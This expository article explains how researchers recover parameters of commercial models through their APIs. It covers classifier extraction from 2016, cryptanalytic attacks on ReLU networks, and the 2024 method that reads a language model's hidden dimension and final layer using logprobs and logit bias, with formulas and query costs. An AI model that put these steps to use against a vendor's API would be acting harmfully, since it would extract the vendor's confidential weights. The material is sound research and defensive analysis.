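# Recovering the parameters of commercial AI models through their APIs, and how the law treats it

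## What a model's API reveals and what it keeps back

Parameter recovery means calculating a machine-learning model's internal numbers from its answers to ordinary queries. It matters for models that their owners never publish, which the public can reach only through an API (application programming interface). An API lets a customer's software send inputs to a hosted model and receive outputs without ever holding the model itself. Researchers recovered the parameters of commercial classifiers this way in 2016. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models for less than $20 in queries. The companies concerned regard such numbers as confidential. Whether a customer may lawfully compute them depends mainly on trade-secret law, and after that on contract, copyright, computer-access law and a few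 newer rules that mention model weights by name.

### Parameters, and why companies withhold them

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model computes. A simple spam filter, for example, might count certain words in an email, multiply each count by a number, add up the results and send the email to the junk folder if the total is high enough. The multipliers are its parameters. A training program starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them over many example emails until the filter sorts the examples well. A large language model has billions of parameters, compared with the filter's few hundred, and combines them in a far more elaborate way, but a training program sets them by the same sort of gradual adjustment. The finished model consists of a very large file of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with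 them. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines, alter it, or sell access to it.

A model's architecture is its design, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Engineers choose it before training, which sets the weights. One of these choices is the hidden dimension, the length of the internal vector from which a language model computes its scores for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that most known standard transformer language models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. A competitor who learns the hidden dimension can therefore guess the model's size, and from that what it costs to run.

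Researchers used to publish these details routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains nothing on the model's architecture or size except that it is a transformer, and nothing on the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI attributed the omission to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Google gave much the same explanation for withholding the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model. Carlini and colleagues quote both companies and explain that such details are kept secret because the models are expensive to train and because a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. Finlayson and colleagues write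 that providers moved to closed models behind paid APIs to protect trade secrets.

An API suits that purpose well. The vendor can charge by the token, watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or replace the model at short notice, and it can do none of this once other people have copies of the weights. The drawback is that every answer the vendor sells is calculated using the secret weights.

### One query, step by step

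Suppose a customer sends the prompt "The capital of France is". The service first splits the text into tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta released, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000.

The tokens then pass through the body of the model, which holds most of the parameters and outputs a single list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. Its length is the hidden dimension *d*, which ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models. This list has to hold all the information the model has computed about how the text should continue.

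The last layer turns the hidden vector into scores. This layer is the output projection matrix *W*, a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every entry in the hidden vector. Finlayson and colleagues call it the softmax matrix, and Carlini and colleagues the embedding projection layer. Multiplying the two gives the logits, one raw score per token:

logits = W · h

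The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each entry in that token's row of *W* by the matching entry of *h* and adding up the products. For the smallest LLaMA model, *W* holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is less than 2% of the model's 7 billion parameters.

Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

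probability of token i = exp(logit i) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit v)]

Here *v* is the size of the vocabulary. The service then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and a prompt produces the hidden vector *h* = (1, 2).

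| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability after adding 3 to the logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 4 | 84.4% | −0.17 | 46.8% |
| Lyon | (0, 1) | 2 | 11.4% | −2.17 | 6.3% |
| the | (−1, 1) | 1 | 4.2% | −3.17 | 46.8% |

The logprob in the fifth column is the natural logarithm of the probability. Paris is 2 higher than Lyon in both the logit and logprob columns, and Lyon is 1 higher than "the" in both, because on the logarithmic scale softmax subtracts the same amount (here 4.17) from every logit. Logprobs therefore reveal the exact gaps between logits but not their overall level, since adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

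The three logits in the table are computed from two hidden numbers, so they can't vary independently of one another, whatever the prompt. The 2024 attacks on commercial models started from that fact.

### What comes back through the API

The customer always gets the chosen token. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, describe the usual arrangement as a "prompt in, text out" interface that hides the weights and internal states. Many APIs have also offered more than text, most commonly the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step.

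Customers have good uses for logprobs. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, gives the example of a program that sorts restaurant reviews. For the review "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", the logprobs are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. With these probabilities, which the answer "Neutral" alone doesn't provide, a business might accept a label automatically when its probability is above, say, 90%, and send the review to a person when the top two labels are close together.

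An API could return every logit for every token it generates. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that did, and they analysed that case only as a step towards attacks on real interfaces. One likely reason is the amount of data, since with a vocabulary of 100,000, a 500-token answer would come with 50 million logits. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that vendors may also be guarding against abuse, since full outputs are useful for training a copycat model.

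An API may also let the customer adjust the calculation through logit bias, an option that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens before softmax. In the last column of the table, a bias of 3 on "the" takes that token from 4% to 47%, level with Paris. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, the permitted range is −100 to 100, and a value at either end should in effect ban or force a token. Developers use the option to block unwanted words and to steer the text, but it also has a use that its designers may not have had in mind. When an API reports logprobs for only the top 20 tokens, a customer can use logit bias to push any other token into the top 20, read its logprob, and correct for the push.

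Vendors differ widely in what their APIs offer, and the newest models offer less. OpenAI still documents logprobs for up to 20 tokens per position, though support depends on the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the logprobs option unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting. Anthropic's Claude models return no probabilities, according to Liu and colleagues' comparison. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that when software written for OpenAI's interface is used with Claude, the service ignores any request for logprobs or logit bias.

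Google's position is harder to determine from its documentation. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes logprobs for up to 20 tokens and has no field for logit bias. But when J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the logprobs were missing, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. A developer in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had received an error message to the same effect. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists other services that still return logprobs, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek (up to 20) and Alibaba's Qwen (up to five).

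Even after an API stops returning logprobs, its choice of token carries information about the logits if users can still set a logit bias, as *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen, 2026) shows.

### Intrusion, recovery and imitation

An outsider can go after what the vendor keeps back in three ways. Intrusion means breaking into the vendor's systems, or bribing an insider, and copying the weight files, which provides every parameter without using the API. Recovery means querying the API as any customer does and calculating parameters, or exact architectural settings, from the responses. This yields some of the vendor's own numbers or mathematically equivalent ones, and for a large language model it has so far yielded only a small part of the whole. Imitation, which engineers call distillation, means training another model on the vendor's model's outputs until it behaves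 similarly. The new model has different parameters, possibly in a different architecture, and need not contain any of the vendor's numbers. Distillation is also an ordinary engineering technique. OpenAI, for example, has a setting that stores a customer's outputs for use in OpenAI's own distillation product.

In law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Misappropriation is the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret. Improper means are ways of acquiring one that the law forbids, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, or inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering is examining and testing a lawfully obtained product to work out how it is made, and US trade-secret law permits it.

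Intrusion is easy to describe as theft, but imitation is not, because the imitator never obtains the model's secret parameters. Recovery has something in common with both. The person doing it obtains parameters the vendor meant to keep secret, but does so by calculating them from answers the customer paid for, without opening the vendor's files or deceiving its employees. It is therefore unclear whether recovery is theft.

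## Solving for the parameters of small models, from 2016 on

The first commercial models whose parameters anyone computed through an API were far smaller than language models. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all ran services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and answered queries about new cases. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for its predictions, which makes little business sense if those people can work out the model themselves. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that they could, sometimes with fewer than fifty queries and school algebra.

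### One equation per query

Every service in the study offered logistic regression, a simple classifier that chooses between two labels. It forms a weighted total of its *d* inputs, like the spam filter described earlier, then adds a constant *b* and converts the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

There are *d* + 1 unknowns, namely the *d* weights in *w* and the constant *b*. The services returned *p* with each label, as a confidence score, and the formula runs just as well backwards:

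ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

The left side is the logit, which the customer can calculate from the API's answer. The customer also knows *x*, having chosen it. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters, and *d* + 1 suitably different queries are enough to solve for all of them.

Suppose the hidden parameters are *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. Three queries recover them:

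| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

The logits in the table come from the unrounded confidence scores. Using only the three decimals shown would give *b* = 0.498 and *w* = (2.000, −0.996), which is close but not exact. In practice, BigML returned five decimal places and Amazon sixteen significant figures.

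Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions trained on six public data sets. The recovered models gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost under ten cents at Google's prices. The size of the training set does not affect the cost. Because no other values of *w* and *b* produce the same probabilities, the solution must be the owner's parameters.

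### More classes and a hidden layer

A classifier with *c* labels has a set of weights for each label and applies softmax to the scores, as a language model does. It has *c*(*d* + 1) unknowns, and each query returns *c* probabilities. The equations are no longer linear, so a program has to start from a guess and adjust it until the predicted probabilities match those from the API. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a five-label model with 530 unknowns. After 265 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases, and after 530 it agreed on all of them. The calculation took about three seconds on a laptop.

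"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (2016) also describes attacks on small neural networks with a hidden layer of 20 units between the inputs and the softmax. One such network had 2,225 unknowns. With 1,112 queries, the copy's predictions matched the original's on 98.17% of test cases but only 94.32% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, they matched on more than 99.9% of both. This agreement is limited evidence of parameter recovery, because when a network has a hidden layer, the search can settle on weights that fit the answers but differ from the original's. The paper did not compare the weights.

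A good copy can still be useful for other attacks. For a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a copy whose probabilities were off by only about a thousandth. They then used it to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data. Reconstructing the faces directly from the original model would have taken around 800,000 queries.

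### Finding the paths through a decision tree

A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, such as whether its size is above 40, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. The tree has no weights to solve for, so an outsider wants to recover the tests and their thresholds instead.

A decision tree's confidence score depends only on the leaf a query reaches and often differs from one leaf to the next, so an attacker can use it to tell leaves apart. In the paper's toy example, a query with size 50 and colour red reaches a certain leaf. Changing the size to 0 or to 100 produces a different score, so there must be a threshold on each side of 50. Repeatedly halving the intervals locates the thresholds at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries the other colours. Each new score belongs to an unvisited leaf, and the attacker repeats the procedure from there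 until no new leaves turn up.

BigML made this easier by accepting incomplete queries. When a case lacked the input needed for the next test, the service returned the answer for the point it had reached in the tree. An empty query therefore returned the answer for the root, and filling in one input at a time revealed which input the root tested. On a tree with 318 leaves, using incomplete queries cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609, and the copy agreed perfectly with the original under either method. Trees are harder to copy when many leaves share a label and score. A spam-detection tree had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct label-and-score pairs. The basic method matched it on 87.2% of test cases, and the method using incomplete queries matched it on 99.7%.

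### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues summarise their attacks on the two live services as follows:

| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Time | Agreement on tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds | 100% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 seconds | 100% |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds | 100% |
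| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | 100% |

Most of that time was spent waiting for replies. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so recovering its two models cost 7 cents and 15 cents. The Digits model has ten labels and 64 inputs, which gives 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and recovering it took 650 queries.

The Adult model took more work because Amazon transformed the inputs before applying the weights. It divided each numerical input into ranges, gave each range its own weight, and documented this process only in part. The researchers found the edges of the ranges by varying one input until the output jumped. They filled the remaining gaps in the documentation by guessing, attempting an extraction and checking whether the result matched.

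The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts, so the experiments exposed no one else's secrets. They did not bypass any login or access control, and they told the affected services about their results in February 2016. For the BigML test, they offered a model for paid queries from one account and recovered it from another, using queries that anyone with a BigML account could have sent.

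### Hiding the confidence scores

An obvious defence is for the API to return less information. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack on softmax models. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than any attack using labels alone.

Returning only labels gives more protection, but an attacker can still recover a two-label linear model with a method that Lowd and Meek published in 2005. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the line between them to find a point on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided. At that point *w* · *x* + *b* = 0, so each boundary point again gives a linear equation. Doubling every parameter would leave the labels unchanged, so the method recovers the parameters only up to a common positive factor. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries per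 model, roughly 50 times as many as with confidence scores.

For softmax models and neural networks, the researchers resorted to training a new model on the labels. With 100 queries per parameter, the new model agreed with the original over 99.9% of the time for softmax models and on about 99% of test cases for small neural networks, which took an average of 108,200 queries. In 2016, an attacker could therefore imitate the behaviour of a neural network even if the vendor hid its scores, but the paper had no way to recover its weights.

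### The kink in a ReLU

Progress on neural networks came from the shape of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that many networks apply to the output of each hidden neuron. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. ReLU keeps the total if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Its graph is a flat line that turns sharply upwards at zero, and this kink makes it possible to recover the network's parameters exactly.

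The output of a network built from ReLUs changes at a constant slope as the input moves, until the value inside some neuron's ReLU crosses zero and the slope jumps. Suppose one hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. While 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is negative, the neuron contributes nothing. Once it is positive, the neuron adds 6 to the slope in the x₁ direction and −3 to the slope in the x₂ direction. All the other neurons contribute the same amounts to the slope just before and just after the crossing, so subtracting the slope on the negative side from the slope on the positive side cancels them and leaves (6, −3).

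The ratio of those two numbers is the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 to −1. The attacker can then work out the bias, because the total is zero at the kink. The attacker can't separate the factor of 3 from the weights, but doesn't need to, because doubling the weights and bias into a neuron and halving the weight out of it leaves every output the same. Such a change is called a symmetry.

The sign of the neuron is a problem, however. A neuron computing ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 1), also multiplied by 3, has its kink in the same place and causes the same jump, because it switches off where the other switches on. The two networks give different outputs elsewhere, so the attacker has to find out which is right, but measurements at the kink don't help.

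Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out the theory of recovering a model from an API that returns gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each input), as some tools for explaining a model's decisions do. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals them all. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* neurons, their algorithm searches along a random line for places where the gradient changes, calculates the difference at each change, and then solves 2*h* linear equations to determine the signs. The number of queries grows roughly as *h* log *h* and doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

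They also tested a cruder method, which trains a copy to match the gradients. According to the survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a copy of one image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

Ordinary prediction APIs don't return gradients, but an attacker can estimate them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) queried a network at one input and again a tiny step away, then divided the change in output by the size of the step, a method called finite differences. To find a kink with few queries, they measured the slope at both ends of an interval, calculated where the two straight lines would meet, and queried that point. If the output matched the value where the lines met, they had found the kink. Otherwise, the interval contained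 more than one.

Their method recovered the first layer's weights with an average error of less than one in a million. It worked only for networks with a single hidden layer and required logits at full 64-bit precision, about sixteen significant digits.

### Treating the network as a cipher

Deeper networks are harder because a kink can come from a neuron in any layer, and an outsider controls only the first layer's inputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, handled both problems with techniques from codebreaking. A cipher uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs, and cryptanalysts test it by choosing pairs of slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. A network similarly turns inputs into outputs, using its weights in place of a key. Cryptographers took decades to learn how to design ciphers that withstand this kind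 of attack, and nobody designs neural networks to withstand it.

Their attack collects many kinks along random lines and treats each as if it came from the first layer. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron will then give the same weights, up to scale. Kinks from deeper layers give results that match nothing else, so the attacker can discard them. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

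About half the neurons in a layer are switched off at any given input, so each kink in a deeper layer reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the program has to combine overlapping partial sets of weights. It also has to refine its estimate of each layer's weights before moving on, because an error of one in a million in the first layer grows to one in ten thousand in the second, which can be enough to ruin the estimate of the third.

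| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | 150,000 | Same label on all 10,000 test images |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Different label on 2 of 10,000 test images |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | Largest weight error about 1 in 700 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 | Largest weight error about 1 in 900 billion |
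| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | Largest weight error about 1 in 140 million |

The deeper networks in the table are tiny mainly because of the sign problem. In the general case, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed that obstacle. Starting at a neuron's kink, the method nudges the input in the direction that changes this neuron's total the most, then in the opposite direction. ReLU blocks the change on the side where the neuron is off and lets it through to the output on the side where it is on. Other neurons add noise, so the method takes a vote over 200 such points. The running time now grows as a power of the network's size instead of exponentially.

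The paper reports an experiment on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. The experiment took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer and recovered only the signs of the neurons, the step that had been infeasible before.

### Recovering weights from labels alone

All these attacks on ReLU networks need numerical outputs, but many services return only a label. An attacker can still find the kinks from labels, because the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces and bends wherever it meets a neuron's kink. The attacker can find points on the boundary with Lowd and Meek's halving method, follow the boundary to a bend, and work out the neuron's weights from the directions of the two pieces that meet there.

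*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Yi Chen, Xiaoyang Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind and reported that extracting a network of 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core. Its sign recovery took exponential time. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Shamir and others presented a method that they said ran in polynomial time.

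Later work found obstacles to turning that result into a working attack. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that a neuron that is almost always on rarely produces a bend. Finding an input at which it switches becomes exponentially harder with depth, and a single such neuron can stop the attack. They proposed recovering such a neuron's weights from their effect on later layers.

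The experiments of 2025 also used information that an API customer doesn't have. Ito, Miura and Todo note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that, for trained networks, the sign-recovery program used the model's internal values to identify which neurons had switched. The 2025 paper also didn't count the time needed to sort about a million bends by neuron, which its authors estimated at weeks.

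In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Zirui Chen, Shi Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time needed to sort 2,000 bends from 847 hours with the earlier method to about a minute. Using labels alone, they recovered the weights, up to sign, of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third layer of a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The first layer took 21 million queries, the second 1.8 billion and the third 4.9 billion. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2.1 billion queries.

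A commercial API provider would notice that many queries. At Amazon's 2016 price and speed, the 1.8 billion queries for one layer of 64 neurons would cost about $180,000 and take nearly six years if sent one at a time.

A month later, Ito and colleagues recovered complete trained networks from labels, without inside information at any step. They believe they were the first to do this for deep ReLU networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs, and the attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active.

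Larger networks remain difficult to reconstruct, even with access to their internals. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had access to the gradients, hidden values and parameters of two image classifiers, but their reconstructions agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

### Why these methods do not reach a production language model

Carlini and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on language models, give five reasons why none of this work scales to a production system.

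Language models take discrete tokens as input, so an attacker can't make the tiny input changes that finite differences require. These models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so they lack the kinks that the attacks look for. The attacks can't handle parts of the architecture such as attention (which combines information from different tokens), layer normalisation (which rescales the hidden vector) and residual connections (which carry a layer's input around it), because the peeling method assumes a plain stack of layers.

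Size is another obstacle. The smallest LLaMA model has nearly 6,000 times as many parameters as the network on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered only the signs. Production APIs also return numbers with limited precision, and rounding would erase the tiny differences that the attacks measure.

Researchers have relaxed some of these limits. Chen and colleagues list attacks on convolutional networks and on networks with other activation functions, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the network's design. But the attacks are still very far from working on commercial models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) describes the polynomial-time attacks as limited to relatively small or simple ReLU networks that typically run in 64-bit arithmetic, and rules them out even for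 its own 16-bit image classifiers.

All of these methods start at the input and work forwards. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues instead started with the last layer, which has no kinks to look for.

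## Recovering the last layer of commercial language models, 2024

A language model computes as many as 100,000 logits from a few thousand hidden numbers, so the logits are related in fixed ways that an outsider can measure. Carlini and colleagues had this idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs then serving models like ChatGPT. Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California independently found the same weakness, and both groups published in March 2024.

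### Many logits from a few hidden numbers

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of its output projection matrix *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the logits a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might produce the following:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
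| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| C | (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7, −1) |

The logits for C are the sum of the logits for A and B because C's hidden vector, (3, 4), is the sum of theirs, (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying by *W* preserves sums. Similar reasoning applies to any other hidden vector. For example, (5, 0) is three times (2, 1) minus (1, 3), so its logits, (5, 0, 5, 5), are three times A's minus B's. Every pair of numbers is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so once an outsider has the logits for A and B, every later logit vector will be a combination of those two. The model can never produce a vector such as (2, 1, 5, 0), because it is not a combination of them.

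The same holds for a model of any size. Carlini and colleagues prove that if the hidden dimension is *d*, an outsider can collect at most *d* independent logit vectors, however large the vocabulary. Once the outsider has *d* of them, every further vector is a combination of those. The maximum is reached if the prompts produce hidden vectors in all *d* directions and no column of *W* is redundant. The researchers consider it very unlikely that a large model would fail either condition.

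The argument also works with logprobs instead of logits. For each prompt, softmax subtracts the same number from every logit, and that number varies between prompts in a way that would spoil the pattern. Finlayson and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average logprob over the whole vocabulary from each logprob. The result is the same as with logits, and it still depends on only *d* hidden numbers.

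### Reading the hidden dimension

Real logits contain rounding errors, so a vector that should be an exact combination of earlier ones never quite is. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to count directions despite such errors. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors extends furthest overall, then the direction at right angles to it along which they extend furthest, and so on. Each direction's singular value measures how far the vectors extend along it overall.

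The singular values of the three logit vectors in the table are 10.68, 2.43 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the hidden dimension is 2. Rounding errors would make the last value a tiny positive number instead of zero, but still far smaller than the second.

To find an unknown hidden dimension *d*, an attacker sends more random prompts than *d* could plausibly be, collects the logit vectors, sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, and looks for the biggest ratio between neighbours. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an openly published model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, they found as many large singular values as prompts, which did not reveal *d*. With 2,560 or 3,072 prompts, the number of large values stayed at about 2,048.

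The drop in singular values is hard to hide with noise. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64 and found that the singular values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. Khilar then added random noise about as large as the logits themselves. The 64th value was then only 2.56 times the 65th, but the drop still came after the 64th.

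The attacker doesn't need logits for every token to find the hidden dimension. A table with logits for 5,000 tokens is enough to find any dimension below 5,000, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The dimension is therefore much cheaper to recover than the layer.

### Recovering the layer itself

The logit vectors also contain the matrix. Put A's and B's logits side by side as columns, and the rows are (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This is *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix *G*, whose columns are the two hidden vectors:

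W · G, where G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3)

The attacker now has a matrix with the same shape as *W* that generates the same set of possible outputs, but doesn't know *G*. No query can reveal *G* completely, because a model with a different last layer and suitably adjusted earlier layers would give identical answers.

With a real model, the attacker applies SVD to all the answers instead of picking *d* of them, which gives a more precise result. SVD writes the table of logit vectors, *Q*, as the product U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. Carlini and colleagues show that the first *d* columns of U · Σ equal *W* · *G* for some *d* × *d* matrix *G*.

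They tested both steps on six open models. To measure the error in a recovered layer, they used the true weights to find the *G* that gave the closest match, then compared the two matrices entry by entry.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
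| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

Random weights would have given an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 670 times that of the recovered weights. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights at 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, as vendors often do to save memory, did not meaningfully change the recovered dimension.

The attack clearly got the width wrong for only one model, GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions. Carlini and colleagues examined 10,000 of the model's hidden vectors directly and found that they spanned only 757 dimensions at the default numerical precision. In 64-bit arithmetic they spanned all 768, but about a dozen of the singular values were much smaller than the rest. The attack underestimates the width in this case because it counts only the dimensions a model uses to an appreciable degree. Khilar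 reproduced the effect by confining a toy model's hidden vectors to fewer dimensions than its nominal width.

The measured value of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B has a different cause. Many models apply layer normalisation just before the last layer, which subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries from each entry. The entries then add up to zero, so the vector can vary in one fewer dimension. Models usually add a constant vector afterwards, which brings the count back up to *d*, at least in exact arithmetic.

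Carlini and colleagues used this quirk to find out which kind of normalisation a model uses. Subtracting the average logit vector from all the others cancels the added constant. If the count then falls by one, the model uses layer normalisation; otherwise it uses the main alternative, RMSNorm, which rescales the hidden vector without subtracting an average. The test correctly identified the normalisation used in the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. It indicated layer normalisation when applied to the logprobs that the team had collected from two of OpenAI's commercial models, ada and babbage, as one would expect from models descended from GPT-2.

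### Rebuilding the logits through a real API

All of this assumes the attacker can see long lists of logits, which production APIs didn't return. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens. An attacker could use these two features to rebuild the whole list, apart from an unknown constant added to every logit.

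Call the most likely token R, and let *i* be a token too unlikely to appear in the top five. Their unknown logits are z_R and z_i. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to token *i* alone, which pushes it into the top five, and reads both logprobs, y_R and y_i. Softmax subtracts the same number *S* from every score, so:

y_R = z_R − S

y_i = z_i + B − S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *S* and leaves y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B. Therefore:

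z_R − z_i = (y_R − y_i) + B

The earlier toy model, which completes "The capital of France is", gives "Paris" a logit of 4, "Lyon" 2 and "the" 1. If the API returns only the top two logprobs, an ordinary query shows only "Paris" and "Lyon". With a bias of 6 on "the", the API returns −0.055 for "the" and −3.055 for "Paris". The difference y_R − y_i is −3, and adding the bias of 6 gives 3, the true gap between the logits of "Paris" and "the".

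Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −*B* where it should have +*B*. In the example, their version would give −9, making "the" far more likely than "Paris" before any bias. Finlayson and colleagues give the equivalent formula with the correct sign.

If the API returns five logprobs per answer, one is used for R and the other four for the tokens being tested. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, recovering the layer takes at least 4,096 prompts, or about 102 million queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at $512 for a model priced like gpt-3.5-turbo. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension could test 5,000 tokens on 5,000 prompts, which takes about 6 million queries.

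All five slots could in theory hold unknown tokens, since the five logprobs give five equations. Both groups worked out the algebra and found that a large bias gives the five tokens almost all of the probability, so the formula depends on the tiny remainder, which is lost to rounding error. In practice, Carlini and colleagues needed more queries with this method and got less accurate logits.

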